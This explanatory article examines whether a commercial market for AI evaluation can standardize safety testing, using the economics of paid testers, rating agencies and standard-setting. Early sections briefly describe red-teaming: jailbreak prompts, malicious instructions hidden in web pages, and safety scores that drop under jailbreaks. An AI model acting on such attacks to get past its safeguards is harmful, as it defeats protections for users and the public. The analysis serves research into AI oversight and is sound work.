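# Can a commercial market for AI evaluation tools standardize safety testing?

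## What AI evaluation firms sell and what standardizing would mean

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do, how it fails and whether it is safe to use. Developers, the companies that build these systems, do much of this testing themselves, but other firms also sell evaluation tools and services. Some sell software that runs tests. Others attack a system to find its weak points, check a developer's safety claims, or issue certificates. Their customers include developers and the banks, hospitals and software companies that use AI systems.

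AI evaluation has few settled rules. Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI calls the field "still the Wild West" in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI. Brown says there is no hard standard for how much testing is enough. Experts disagree about whether competition among evaluation firms will produce one, and whether it would be demanding.

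### The products and who relies on them

The software platform is the product outsiders are least likely to see. With LangChain's LangSmith, for example, a team building a customer-service chatbot can store a few hundred sample questions, run each new version of the chatbot against them and compare the scores. The team's employer pays for the platform, and its engineers use the results to decide whether the new version goes live. Because the team is testing for its own purposes, it has little reason to want a flattering score. Sacra's *Procurement Barriers Favor In-Provider Evals*, a piece of investor research, attributes the product's appeal to convenience, because the tests sit beside the tools engineers already use to build the application.

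Red-teaming means hiring people to attack a system before someone hostile does, for example by talking a model into explaining how to make a weapon, or by hiding a malicious instruction in a web page that the system will read. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to red-team its models and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Anthropic pays the firm that evaluates it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. The findings bear on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, but it is unclear how much of them the public will see, because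 no standard yet governs what evaluators working inside a developer should report.

Many smaller customers cannot tell whether a red-teaming vendor can test how a system behaves in real use or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards), according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language across twelve categories of hazard. MLCommons publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test. The consortium's members fund its work. Anyone can read the grades, and companies can use them to choose a model to build on. Commercial firms fund public scores another way. Sacra's *Public Benchmarks Enable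 Private Evaluations* describes companies, including Arena, whose free public rankings advertise the private testing they sell.

An audit covers the developer's conduct as well as its product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for outside verification of a developer's claims and practices by people with access to non-public information. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, did something close to this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the reviewers' sources: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Donations fund METR, which says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies also give it access and tokens,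 the units in which they meter use of their models. METR publishes its reviews, which mostly help readers decide how far to believe the developer.

The last product is the certificate, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first auditing firm authorized to do the assessments. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's controls, helps close them, and attacks the agent with test scenarios. An auditor then examines the evidence. The company selling the agent pays, often because its customers' purchasing departments have begun to ask for proof. Those customers see the certificate when deciding whether to buy. Insurers may rely on it too. LRQA, another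 assessment firm, reports that certification enabled ElevenLabs to insure its voice agents.

A certificate therefore has to persuade people who took no part in the testing, so its terms matter. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the applicant chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to use. AIUC writes the framework, formally approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders answer that the insurance discourages lax certification, since they would bear losses on any agent they had certified too easily.

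### Two groups of customers

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, distinguish two markets that public debate tends to treat as one. One serves the many organisations that deploy AI systems built by others. The other serves frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

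The deployers' market is the large one. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 government study that found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists. The industry employed more than 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion in value. Much of the work is custom. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a carmaker that feared its AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. No existing benchmark covered that, so her firm had to invent a test. Evaluators in this market also tend not to know how the underlying model was built, because their clients bought the model and do not know either.

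Only a small group tests frontier models before release, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, now Accenture, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Access to the models is scarce in this market. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have since received this access and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Kalkar and colleagues observe that a frontier developer sets the terms whether it pays the evaluator or only grants it access. Evidence from one market may not apply to the other, because a hospital dissatisfied with its red-teaming vendor can find a new one, while an evaluator that loses a frontier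 developer's goodwill has very few others to turn to.

### Format, method and pass mark

Standardizing AI tests can mean agreeing on a format, a method or a pass mark. A format standard specifies how to write, run and record a test, so that different tools can exchange the files. A method standard specifies what to test and how, so that two evaluators would get comparable results from the same system. A pass mark specifies which result is good enough.

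Take a common safety test: does a chatbot refuse when someone asks how to make a poison gas?

To standardize format, evaluators would need to agree on what to record, including the wording of the prompt, the exact model version, its full reply, the score, and who or what assigned it. A shared layout lets one firm's software open another's results. Open-source frameworks such as Inspect and HELM are a start, but Fathom says the field still lacks common formats for reporting results.

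Agreement on method is harder to reach because there is much more to settle. An evaluator has to choose how many requests to send, in which languages, and whether to disguise them. It must also decide how many times to try and whether a vague or partly wrong recipe counts as a refusal. These choices, together with any software tools given to the model, make up the test setup and can change the result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations also said that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and budget around it.

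A pass mark then sets which results count as passing. Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer in 0.4% of attempts and, for simplicity, that every attempt is independent and every request equally risky. Two invented vendors test it with the same 1,000 requests and save their results in the same format. Vendor A makes each request once. Vendor B makes each request ten times and records a failure if any of the ten replies is harmful, so its expected failure rate is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 3.9%.

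| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Shared | Shared |
| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 requests | 4 (0.4%) | 39 (3.9%) |
| Highest failure rate allowed | 0.1% | 5% |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

The two vendors produced interchangeable files but opposite verdicts. Vendor B ran the harder test but still passed the chatbot because its limit was fifty times looser. A buyer who saw only the verdicts would probably assume Vendor A was the more careful tester, which would be wrong as far as method goes.

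AILuminate grades a system against a reference model, which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes as a composite of the two best-performing open-weight models (models anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference. If the reference model gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts, a system at 2.9% would still be "Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, a violation rate below 0.1%. Buyers can use the lower grades to compare systems, but not to establish that the remaining rate of harm is acceptable.

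### Why uniform is not the same as rigorous

A test is uniform if it gives comparable results whoever runs it, and rigorous if it would catch a dangerous failure when one exists. Agreeing on format and method makes tests uniform but not necessarily rigorous.

AILuminate, which puts every system through the same prompts, shows the gap. At its launch, no developer had seen the test prompts in advance, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). This is good work on uniformity, but the safety benchmark covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, and someone determined to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot will not stop at one plain question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary conditions, but that safety fell in every model tested when the prompts were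 jailbreaks. MLCommons is open about the restriction and has a separate jailbreak benchmark in draft. Still, if buyers adopted the ordinary grade as the industry's standard, an amateur attacker could get around that standard.

Rigorous work is often idiosyncratic. Chowdhury's distracted-driving test may have been exactly what the carmaker needed, but there is no second carmaker's score to compare it with. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research describes a further problem with audits of frontier developers. An assessor who wants private information needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer will be warier of sharing secrets if the outcome is a ranking against its rivals. Shlegeris classifies METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as hard to compare across companies, and METR's own Frontier Risk Report as very hard to compare,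 deliberately so. But he rates the tests that METR and the UK institute run for dangerous capabilities as easy to compare.

### The optimistic and the pessimistic answer

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has made the fullest case that a market can standardize safety testing. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), which she wrote with a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that legislatures struggle to turn legal duties into technical requirements as fast as AI changes, and that if they leave this to the industry, private companies end up making choices that belong to the public. The paper proposes that governments decide what outcomes AI systems must achieve and license private organizations to check whether they do. Developers would have to buy this service, and the licensed organizations would compete to provide it.

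In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) apply the idea to a bill before the US Congress. They write that developers now decide "what counts as passing". They argue that guaranteed demand would draw engineers and security researchers out of the AI companies into a separate profession and give insurers evidence they could trust. Freedman heads Fathom, which promotes this model and predicts in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* that competition will set off "a race to the top on evaluations". California enacted a voluntary version in September 2026.

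Under this approach, the government still regulates the market. It sets something like the pass mark, and the firms compete over method. A verifier prospers by finding a better or cheaper way to establish that a system meets the required outcome, and loses its licence if it approves systems without properly checking them. But as the two invented vendors illustrate, a shared pass mark means little if a verifier can choose a method that makes it easy to reach, so somebody has to be able to judge the methods.

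Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks nobody will judge private verifiers well enough. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that a verifier that depends on repeat business from the developers it clears has good reason to be lenient, and that a developer free to choose will pick a lenient verifier. This evaluator shopping is likely to lead to a race to the bottom, in which testers win clients by being less demanding. His precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. He doubts that licensing would solve the problem, because a public body would need expertise to spot a lenient verifier, and private verifiers were hired because it lacked that expertise.

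Weil also responds to the optimists' favourite example, Underwriters Laboratories, the private company whose safety mark appears on electrical goods. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet the mark is still worth having. He argues that this works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it would burn, so buyers want the test to be strict. But a frontier model that breaks into a stranger's computer network harms someone who never bought anything and so can't press for stricter tests by refusing to buy.

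He does not reject all private testing. He argues that competition makes testing accurate when testers pay for their mistakes, so he would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers commission the evaluations. He concedes that this works only for losses an insurer could cover. If a catastrophe were large enough to bankrupt the insurer, the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

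## Economic theory of paid testers and shared methods

Weil's warning about lenient verifiers and Hadfield's hope for better methods both draw on older economics. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled markets in which experts, mostly doctors, mechanics and credit-rating agencies, sell judgements that their customers cannot check. In separate work, economists have studied when rival firms adopt a common standard. Little of this work concerns AI, but it shows which facts about buyers, fees and disclosure determine whether competition helps.

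### Why a lenient tester can win

Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Shoppers can inspect clothes before paying and judge wine after drinking it, two examples from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). But a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing.

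Buyers can't easily judge the quality of a safety test, even after relying on it. Suppose a chatbot that passes a thorough test has a 1% chance of doing serious harm within a year, and one that passes a careless test has a 3% chance. A hospital that gets through the year without an accident has learned almost nothing about which kind of test it relied on, because the chance of such a year was 99% with the thorough test and 97% with the careless one.

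*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) examines when a market by itself deters fraud in expert services. The answer depends largely on whether the expert is liable for an inadequate job and whether the customer can verify which service the expert performed. A shared format for test records would help with verification because a buyer could see which tests the tester ran, but the buyer still couldn't tell from the format whether they were the right tests.

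To see how leniency wins clients, take a developer for whom a pass is worth 100 in extra sales and a test costs 10. A strict tester passes 60% of the systems it examines and a lenient tester passes 95%. A developer who doesn't yet know how its system will do can expect these profits:

- Strict: 0.60 × 100 − 10 = 50
- Lenient: 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85

The developer expects to make 35 more with the lenient tester, unless buyers value that tester's pass less. If they discount it by a fraction d, the developer expects 0.95 × 100 × (1 − d) − 10. This is less than the 50 it expects with the strict tester only if d is greater than 1 − 60/95, or about 37%. This threshold doesn't depend on the fee as long as both testers charge the same. If the strict tester had to charge 20 because its work was more careful, the discount would have to exceed 47%.

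Whether buyers can be expected to apply a 37% discount depends on what they know. Suppose the strict tester makes no mistakes and passes the 60 of every 100 systems that are safe, while the lenient tester passes those 60 plus 35 of the 40 unsafe ones. If an unsafe system is worth nothing to its buyer, a system with a lenient pass is worth on average 60/95 of one with a strict pass. A well-informed buyer would therefore pay 37% less for it, which is exactly the discount that cancels the developer's gain. The lenient tester would do even worse over time, because developers who knew their systems were safe would pay for the strict test to get the full price. Once they had left, a lenient pass would be a sign of a bad system.

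So a race to the bottom requires buyers who cannot tell the testers apart, or who have no reason to care because the harm falls on someone else, as Weil argues for frontier models. It can happen even if some buyers are informed. If informed buyers treat a lenient pass as worthless and the rest trust every pass, the average markdown on a lenient pass equals the informed buyers' share of the market. Lenient testing is profitable until that share reaches 37%.

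Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model a market in which sophisticated investors understand a rating agency's incentives and naive ones believe its ratings. The agency learns, with some error, whether an investment is good or bad, and can report whatever it likes to the issuer who pays it. It inflates ratings more when more investors are naive and when it expects to lose less if caught. Bolton and colleagues suggest that both conditions hold in a boom, because investors check less for themselves. By the same reasoning, AI certificates would be least reliable during a rush of first-time corporate buyers, which is also when certifiers can grow most easily.

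### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

There is also a theoretical case for competition. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models markets in which certifiers learn a product's quality and then choose how much to tell buyers. In these markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, but competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

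A small invented market shows why. Three developers have systems worth 0, 50 and 100 to buyers, who cannot tell them apart and assume that any system without a certificate is worth 0. A monopoly certifier that publishes exact scores can charge 50 and get two clients, or charge 100 and get one, so it earns 100 either way. It earns more if it withholds the scores and gives all three developers the same certificate. Buyers will then pay the average value, 50, for any certified system, so each developer will pay up to 50 for the certificate and the certifier can earn 150.

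Now a rival tester offers exact scores for 40. The developer with the best system buys one, sells its system for 100 and keeps 60 instead of nothing. Without that developer, the common certificate is worth only 25, so the developer with the middling system wants an exact score too. Competition reveals the information because developers with better systems will pay to distinguish themselves from the rest.

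The result is encouraging for AI testing, but it assumes that certifiers keep to the disclosure rules they announce. Bolton and colleagues point out that rating agencies make no such commitment and can misreport. Lizzeri's model also takes product quality as fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that a certificate that reveals nothing at least gives producers no reason to bribe the certifier, but that producers who can choose how much to invest in quality need an informative certificate to make the investment worthwhile. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), the presence of a profit-seeking certifier raises quality, but not to the level producers would choose if buyers were fully informed.

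According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratories and similar certifiers typically keep exact test results confidential and announce only that a product passed. The paper contrasts two American labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which the government requires on large appliances, gives the expected energy use and cost. If AI certification follows this pattern, buyers may get test scores only if a law requires their disclosure.

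### When reputation restrains a tester

Rating agencies accused of laxity usually reply that their reputation is worth more to them than any client. This can be true if laxity is likely enough to be exposed. Suppose an evaluator makes $10 million a year from honest testing and could make an extra $5 million this year by going easy on its clients. If it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, its future profits are worth $90 million today. If exposure would eliminate those profits, honesty is more profitable when the chance of exposure is above 5/90, or about 6%.

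A careless evaluator of a customer-service chatbot that gives wrong answers every day runs a much higher risk of exposure than that. For a test of whether a model could help someone cause a rare catastrophe, the chance of exposure might be 1%, so the evaluator accepts an expected loss of $0.9 million to gain $5 million.

An evaluator with other business has more to lose from exposure. If the same evaluator also made $100 million a year from clients who would leave after a scandal, exposure would cost it $990 million, and even a 1% chance of that would outweigh the gain. Similarly, in the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation disciplines a credit-rating agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. According to Bolton and colleagues' summary of the work, when complex products dominate its income, the agency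 can follow a cycle in which it rates accurately until investors trust it and then uses that trust to sell inflated ratings.

This favours a diversified firm such as Accenture over a start-up that sells only AI certificates, provided that the firm's other clients would leave over a poor red-teaming report. A consultancy's tax and software clients might not care much about one. Accenture's advantage would also shrink if one developer supplied a large part of its income.

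A good reputation may not require good testing. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliable ratings. A rating agency combines public information with its analysts' private findings, which can conflict. An evaluator that privately finds a danger in a model everyone else considers safe may look incompetent for reporting it, particularly if the danger takes years to appear. Agreeing with the consensus is safer for the evaluator's reputation, even though the private finding is the only information its client's customers couldn't have gotten elsewhere.

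### Honest testers, selected results

A developer can also get a misleading result even when every tester is honest. Suppose a system's true safety score is 70, and each tester's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points because testers word their questions differently and use different scoring rules. The developer hires several testers and publishes the best score.

The size of the distortion follows from the normal distribution. Any of the n scores can be the highest, and the other n − 1 must then be lower, so the highest error has density n·φ(x)·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ(x) is the probability density of an error x and Φ(x) is the probability of a smaller error. Averaging x over this density gives the expected excess.

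| Tests commissioned | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Average published score when the truth is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 76.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 77.5 |

A buyer who knew that the developer had commissioned five tests could subtract 4.7 points. But the published report looks the same whether it describes the only test or the best of twenty.

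The gain from picking the best of several scores grows with the noise in them. Skreta and Veldkamp, whose model Bolton and colleagues summarise, assume that rating agencies always tell the truth and find that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to exploit naive investors by shopping around. This finding supports standardising test methods. If a common test setup halved the standard deviation to 2 points, the best of five scores would be only 2.3 points too high on average. A common setup would also make testers tend to err in the same direction, which leaves less to choose between. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, picking the best of five scores adds an average of 0.82 standard deviations instead of 1.16. Uniform testing would therefore make published scores less inflated even if the test got no harder, although any error that all the testers shared would remain.

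The same trick works with pass-or-fail results. Suppose honest agencies each wrongly approve a bad product one time in five, independently of each other. The chance that a bad product gets at least one approval to publish is then 20% with one agency, 36% with two, and 67% with five. When a seller publishes only one of two possible approvals, a sophisticated buyer suspects that the missing report was bad, but a naive buyer considers only the approval. This is why Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even when both rate by the same rules a single agency would use.

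Their finding seems to contradict Lizzeri's, but the two models differ in who controls disclosure. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers decide what to publish, and buyers correctly infer what it means when a result isn't published. In the ratings model, the issuer decides, and some buyers infer nothing from a missing rating. AI evaluation under contract looks more like the ratings model wherever the developer can withhold a report.

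Bolton and colleagues then test remedies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies under which issuers pay upfront, regardless of the rating. In the model this makes agencies truthful, because they no longer lose a fee by giving bad news, but issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. Adding mandatory disclosure of every rating stops that. Having investors pay also works, though it may take more government supervision. Under all three plans, however, agencies have less reason to spend money on investigating, because they get their fee whatever they find.

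Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which a platform between issuers and agencies arranges and pays for the rating. In the earlier example, the developer would no longer choose the tester, so it could not gain 35 by picking the lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists similar options for AI, including payment by insurers, business customers, or from a pool that a regulator runs. It recommends none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how they work in practice.

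Selection can also build up over time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. To imitate public reporting, each round adds a noisy new measurement, which replaces a developer's published score only if it is higher. Even if a system never improved, 40 rounds under this rule would raise its published score by about 2.2 standard deviations.

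Dave and colleagues use the simulation to ask whether evaluators should keep test questions private. Keeping them private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, because hiding the questions also changed which abilities earned credit. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, since they set many of the simulation's quantities by hand.

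### How rival vendors come to share a method

Whether vendors will agree on a method is a separate problem, which economists treat as a coordination game. In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) explain that firms can fight over whose standard wins, or adopt a common one and compete within it on price and service. Firms don't always prefer the same kind of competition.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) sets out the payoffs for two firms when each gains from sharing a standard, and gains a bit more if that standard is its own. The table below applies this scheme to two invented vendors of AI tests, with yearly profits in millions of dollars and Vendor 1's profit first. The second column of figures adds customers who are locked in, and the third adds buyers who demand a common method.

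| Outcome | No lock-in | Vendor 1 earns 6 from locked-in customers | Lock-in, and buyers withhold 5 from each vendor if there is no shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own method | 6, 6 | 12, 6 | 7, 1 |
| Both use Vendor 1's method | 11, 8 | 11, 8 | 11, 8 |
| Both use Vendor 2's method | 8, 11 | 8, 11 | 8, 11 |

Without lock-in, both vendors are better off sharing either method than keeping separate ones. They may argue for a long time over which to choose, but both want to agree.

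Lock-in changes Vendor 1's payoffs. Its customers have years of scores that they can't compare with other vendors' scores, so leaving is hard and Vendor 1 can charge more. A shared method would make leaving easier. Vendor 1 now earns 12 by keeping its method separate and 11 even if the industry adopts that method, so it blocks agreement. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) compares such conflicts to a "pesky little brother" game, in which one player wants to match the other, who wants to get away. Here, Vendor 1 would change its test if Vendor 2 copied it.

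Large customers can push vendors toward a shared method by refusing to accept results from incompatible ones. If this refusal costs each vendor 5, Vendor 1 earns only 7 by holding out and prefers either shared method. Vendor 1 will accept its own method as the standard if the penalty exceeds 1, but will accept its rival's only if the penalty exceeds 4. Makers of chip-verification software once sold incompatible methods but eventually adopted a common one.

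Pressure from a large customer is one of four routes to compatibility that Farrell and Simcoe describe. The others are a standards war in the marketplace, negotiation in a standard-setting organisation, and converters that translate between systems. All four could produce a common format for AI tests, but converters are much less useful for standardising test methods. Software can translate one vendor's files into another's layout, but if a method requires ten attempts at each dangerous request and a vendor made only one, a converter cannot supply the other nine.

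Standards wars and negotiations both take time. Buyers who fear choosing the losing standard may wait, as some did when rival 56K modems came on sale. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that an industry can stay with an old standard even when every firm would rather move, because no firm is sure the others will follow. In 1988 they compared committees with markets and found that committees were slower but more likely to reach agreement.

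Farrell and Simcoe also observe that firms like to standardize the parts that complement their own technology and to keep differences where they have an advantage. This predicts that AI evaluation vendors will agree on formats well before they agree on methods. A shared file format makes every vendor's platform more useful, whereas a shared set of attacks would turn a red-teaming firm's main asset into a commodity. Vendors also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a developer that knows the test can train its system to pass it. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors need to keep some methods private.

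None of this ensures that the shared method will be good. Farrell and Simcoe report a long dispute over whether standards wars tend to select the better technology. They also note that when performance is hard to measure, users grow sceptical of sponsors' claims about their own designs. If developers pay for the testing, they will favour the method that is cheapest and easiest to pass. Vendors could then solve their coordination problem by agreeing on a lenient test.

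In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the sponsor of a technology can choose among several standard-setting bodies or certifiers, and picks the friendliest one whose approval will still persuade users. The less attractive the technology looks to users, the tougher that body has to be.

Suppose buyers adopt an AI system only when they are at least 80% confident that it is safe, and every tester passes all safe systems but also some unsafe ones. If buyers are already 70% confident in a well-known developer's system, a pass will convince them even if the tester lets through about 58% of unsafe systems. If they are only 40% confident in an unknown start-up's system, the tester can let through no more than about 17%. The developers that buyers trust most can therefore convince them with the weakest tests, and if that trust is misplaced, such a test is unlikely to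 correct it.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield's proposal is meant to keep competition while removing the reward for leniency. It dates from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which Clark and Hadfield first released in December 2019. Developers can switch between licensed firms, called private regulators, whenever they like and compare them on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark argue that developers cannot shop for leniency because a regulator has to meet the government's targets to get and keep its licence. In the earlier example, the government would close down any tester whose pass rate was 95% when it should be 60%.

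This is easiest to believe when officials can count the outcome. For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum accident rate and track the accidents of the cars that each regulator oversees. For frontier AI, Hadfield and Clark imagine licensing companies to test whether models could help terrorists make biological weapons. This case is harder because there is no accident rate to track, so a panel of experts would judge whether a company's testing "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable". The panel would be assessing the company's methods, which raises Weil's doubt about public expertise again. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to hire more technical experts.

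The proposal also deliberately lets methods vary. In one of Hadfield and Clark's illustrations, seven private regulators check facial-recognition systems for fairness. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results and one convenes human panels. One country licenses all seven, another rejects the panels, and a third rejects the data audits. A developer can choose any regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to operate. Only the three that use statistical tests are licensed in all three countries, so a developer that wants to operate in all of them would tend to choose one of those. The market might converge on one method this way, but the proposal doesn't require it to.

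Hadfield and Clark list several conditions for the scheme to work. There must be enough developers to support several regulators, which they doubt would happen if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. Developers must be able to switch regulators easily, and the government may need to cap each regulator's market share. Regulators might help by reporting rivals that cheat, but the threat to revoke a licence must be credible. Hadfield and Clark cite two cases where oversight failed. Rating agencies before 2008 had no formal government oversight and were largely free of liability, and the US aviation regulator's supervision of Boeing was underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

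*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the proposal as a mathematical game in which AI companies race for a prize. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools, which cost it 1 unit and catch unsafe companies 60% of the time in the main example. A regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. Companies see whether the regulator has invested before they act, and can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it has invested. Over time, both companies and regulators copy their most successful peers.

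The model compares two ways for a government to pay regulators. A bounty pays 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment gives every regulator the 1.2 units, but the government takes it back on discovering that the regulator missed something unsafe. The paper's formulas give these net payoffs:

| How companies behave | Bounty: regulator invests | Bounty: does not invest | Vigilant: regulator invests | Vigilant: does not invest |
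|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only when watched | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The outcome depends on the top row, where the regulator buys good tools, companies that watch it become safe, and it has nobody to catch. Under a bounty, the regulator then gets nothing back for the 1 unit it spent, and a larger bounty would make no difference. Regulators in the model therefore learn to stop investing, and companies behave as if there were no regulator. The vigilant payment instead rewards the regulator for having deterred companies from being unsafe.

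Vigilant payments don't work perfectly. If companies become safe out of habit, as in the bottom row, a regulator earns more by cutting its investment, and unsafe behaviour can then return. Bova and colleagues find that many regulators, though not all, invest where it matters, in situations where society would prefer caution but each company gains by racing. A government inspector with the same detection rate deterred every unsafe company in those situations. It did worse elsewhere because it kept slowing companies down when the risk was too low to justify it. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to outsiders, this excess regulation mattered much less, and stronger enforcement became worthwhile.

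Bova and colleagues point out that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if regulators win trust and future work by catching companies out. This is a practical concern for AI evaluation because red-teaming firms often advertise the flaws they have found. A firm whose good work has led its clients to build safer systems would have less to advertise.

However, the model doesn't test the main objection to regulatory markets. It assigns companies to regulators, so no company can look for a lenient one, and it doesn't include collusion. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably. In their formula, the vigilant payment has to exceed the profit a regulator gives up by investing, which is 1 unit in the main example. If lenient regulators could charge their clients an extra 2 units, the government would have to pay more than 3.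 The government would also need its own way to find unsafe systems that regulators had missed, because its threat to take the money back depends on finding them.

### Facts that would tell the mechanisms apart

Lenient testing and selective reporting both inflate published scores, but repeating the test can distinguish them. Suppose the original tester repeats the test without knowing whose system it is. If the developer published the best of five honest scores, the new score will be 1.16 standard deviations lower on average. If the tester simply uses an easy test, the new score will be just as inflated, and only a stricter tester would produce a lower one. A tester that was favouring its client might become strict once it no longer knew who the client was, so it would help to have a neutral tester examine the same system too. A public register of every commissioned test would also help,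 because it would reveal selective reporting but not leniency.

Researchers can test whether competition causes leniency by comparing results before and after a new tester enters the market. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that credit ratings became more favorable to issuers and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Changing who chooses and pays the tester, while keeping the test the same, would isolate the effect of the fee.

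Signs of convergence are easier to observe. If customers can change vendors and still use their old records, the industry has a common format. If two vendors test the same system separately and get the same result, the industry has something close to a common method. Agreement soon after a large buyer sets a deadline suggests that buyers' pressure caused it, while agreement without a deadline suggests that vendors had little lock-in to protect. To measure rigour, someone has to plant known faults in AI systems and count how many each vendor finds. The market has standardized a weak test if vendors' results grow more alike while the vendors keep missing the same faults.

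## Experiments and statistical studies of inspectors paid by the inspected

To show that inspectors are lenient toward those who pay them, researchers need a way to check the inspectors' findings. In a few industries they can do this, by measuring a factory's wastewater a second time or waiting to see which borrowers default. Most of these studies compare existing markets, but in the Indian state of Gujarat a team of economists changed the rules for some inspectors and not for others.

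### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the regulator thought the reports were worthless and barely reviewed them. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), which would not have covered the sampling and laboratory work.

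Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this market for 233 plants, which they picked at random from 473 around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The trial ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
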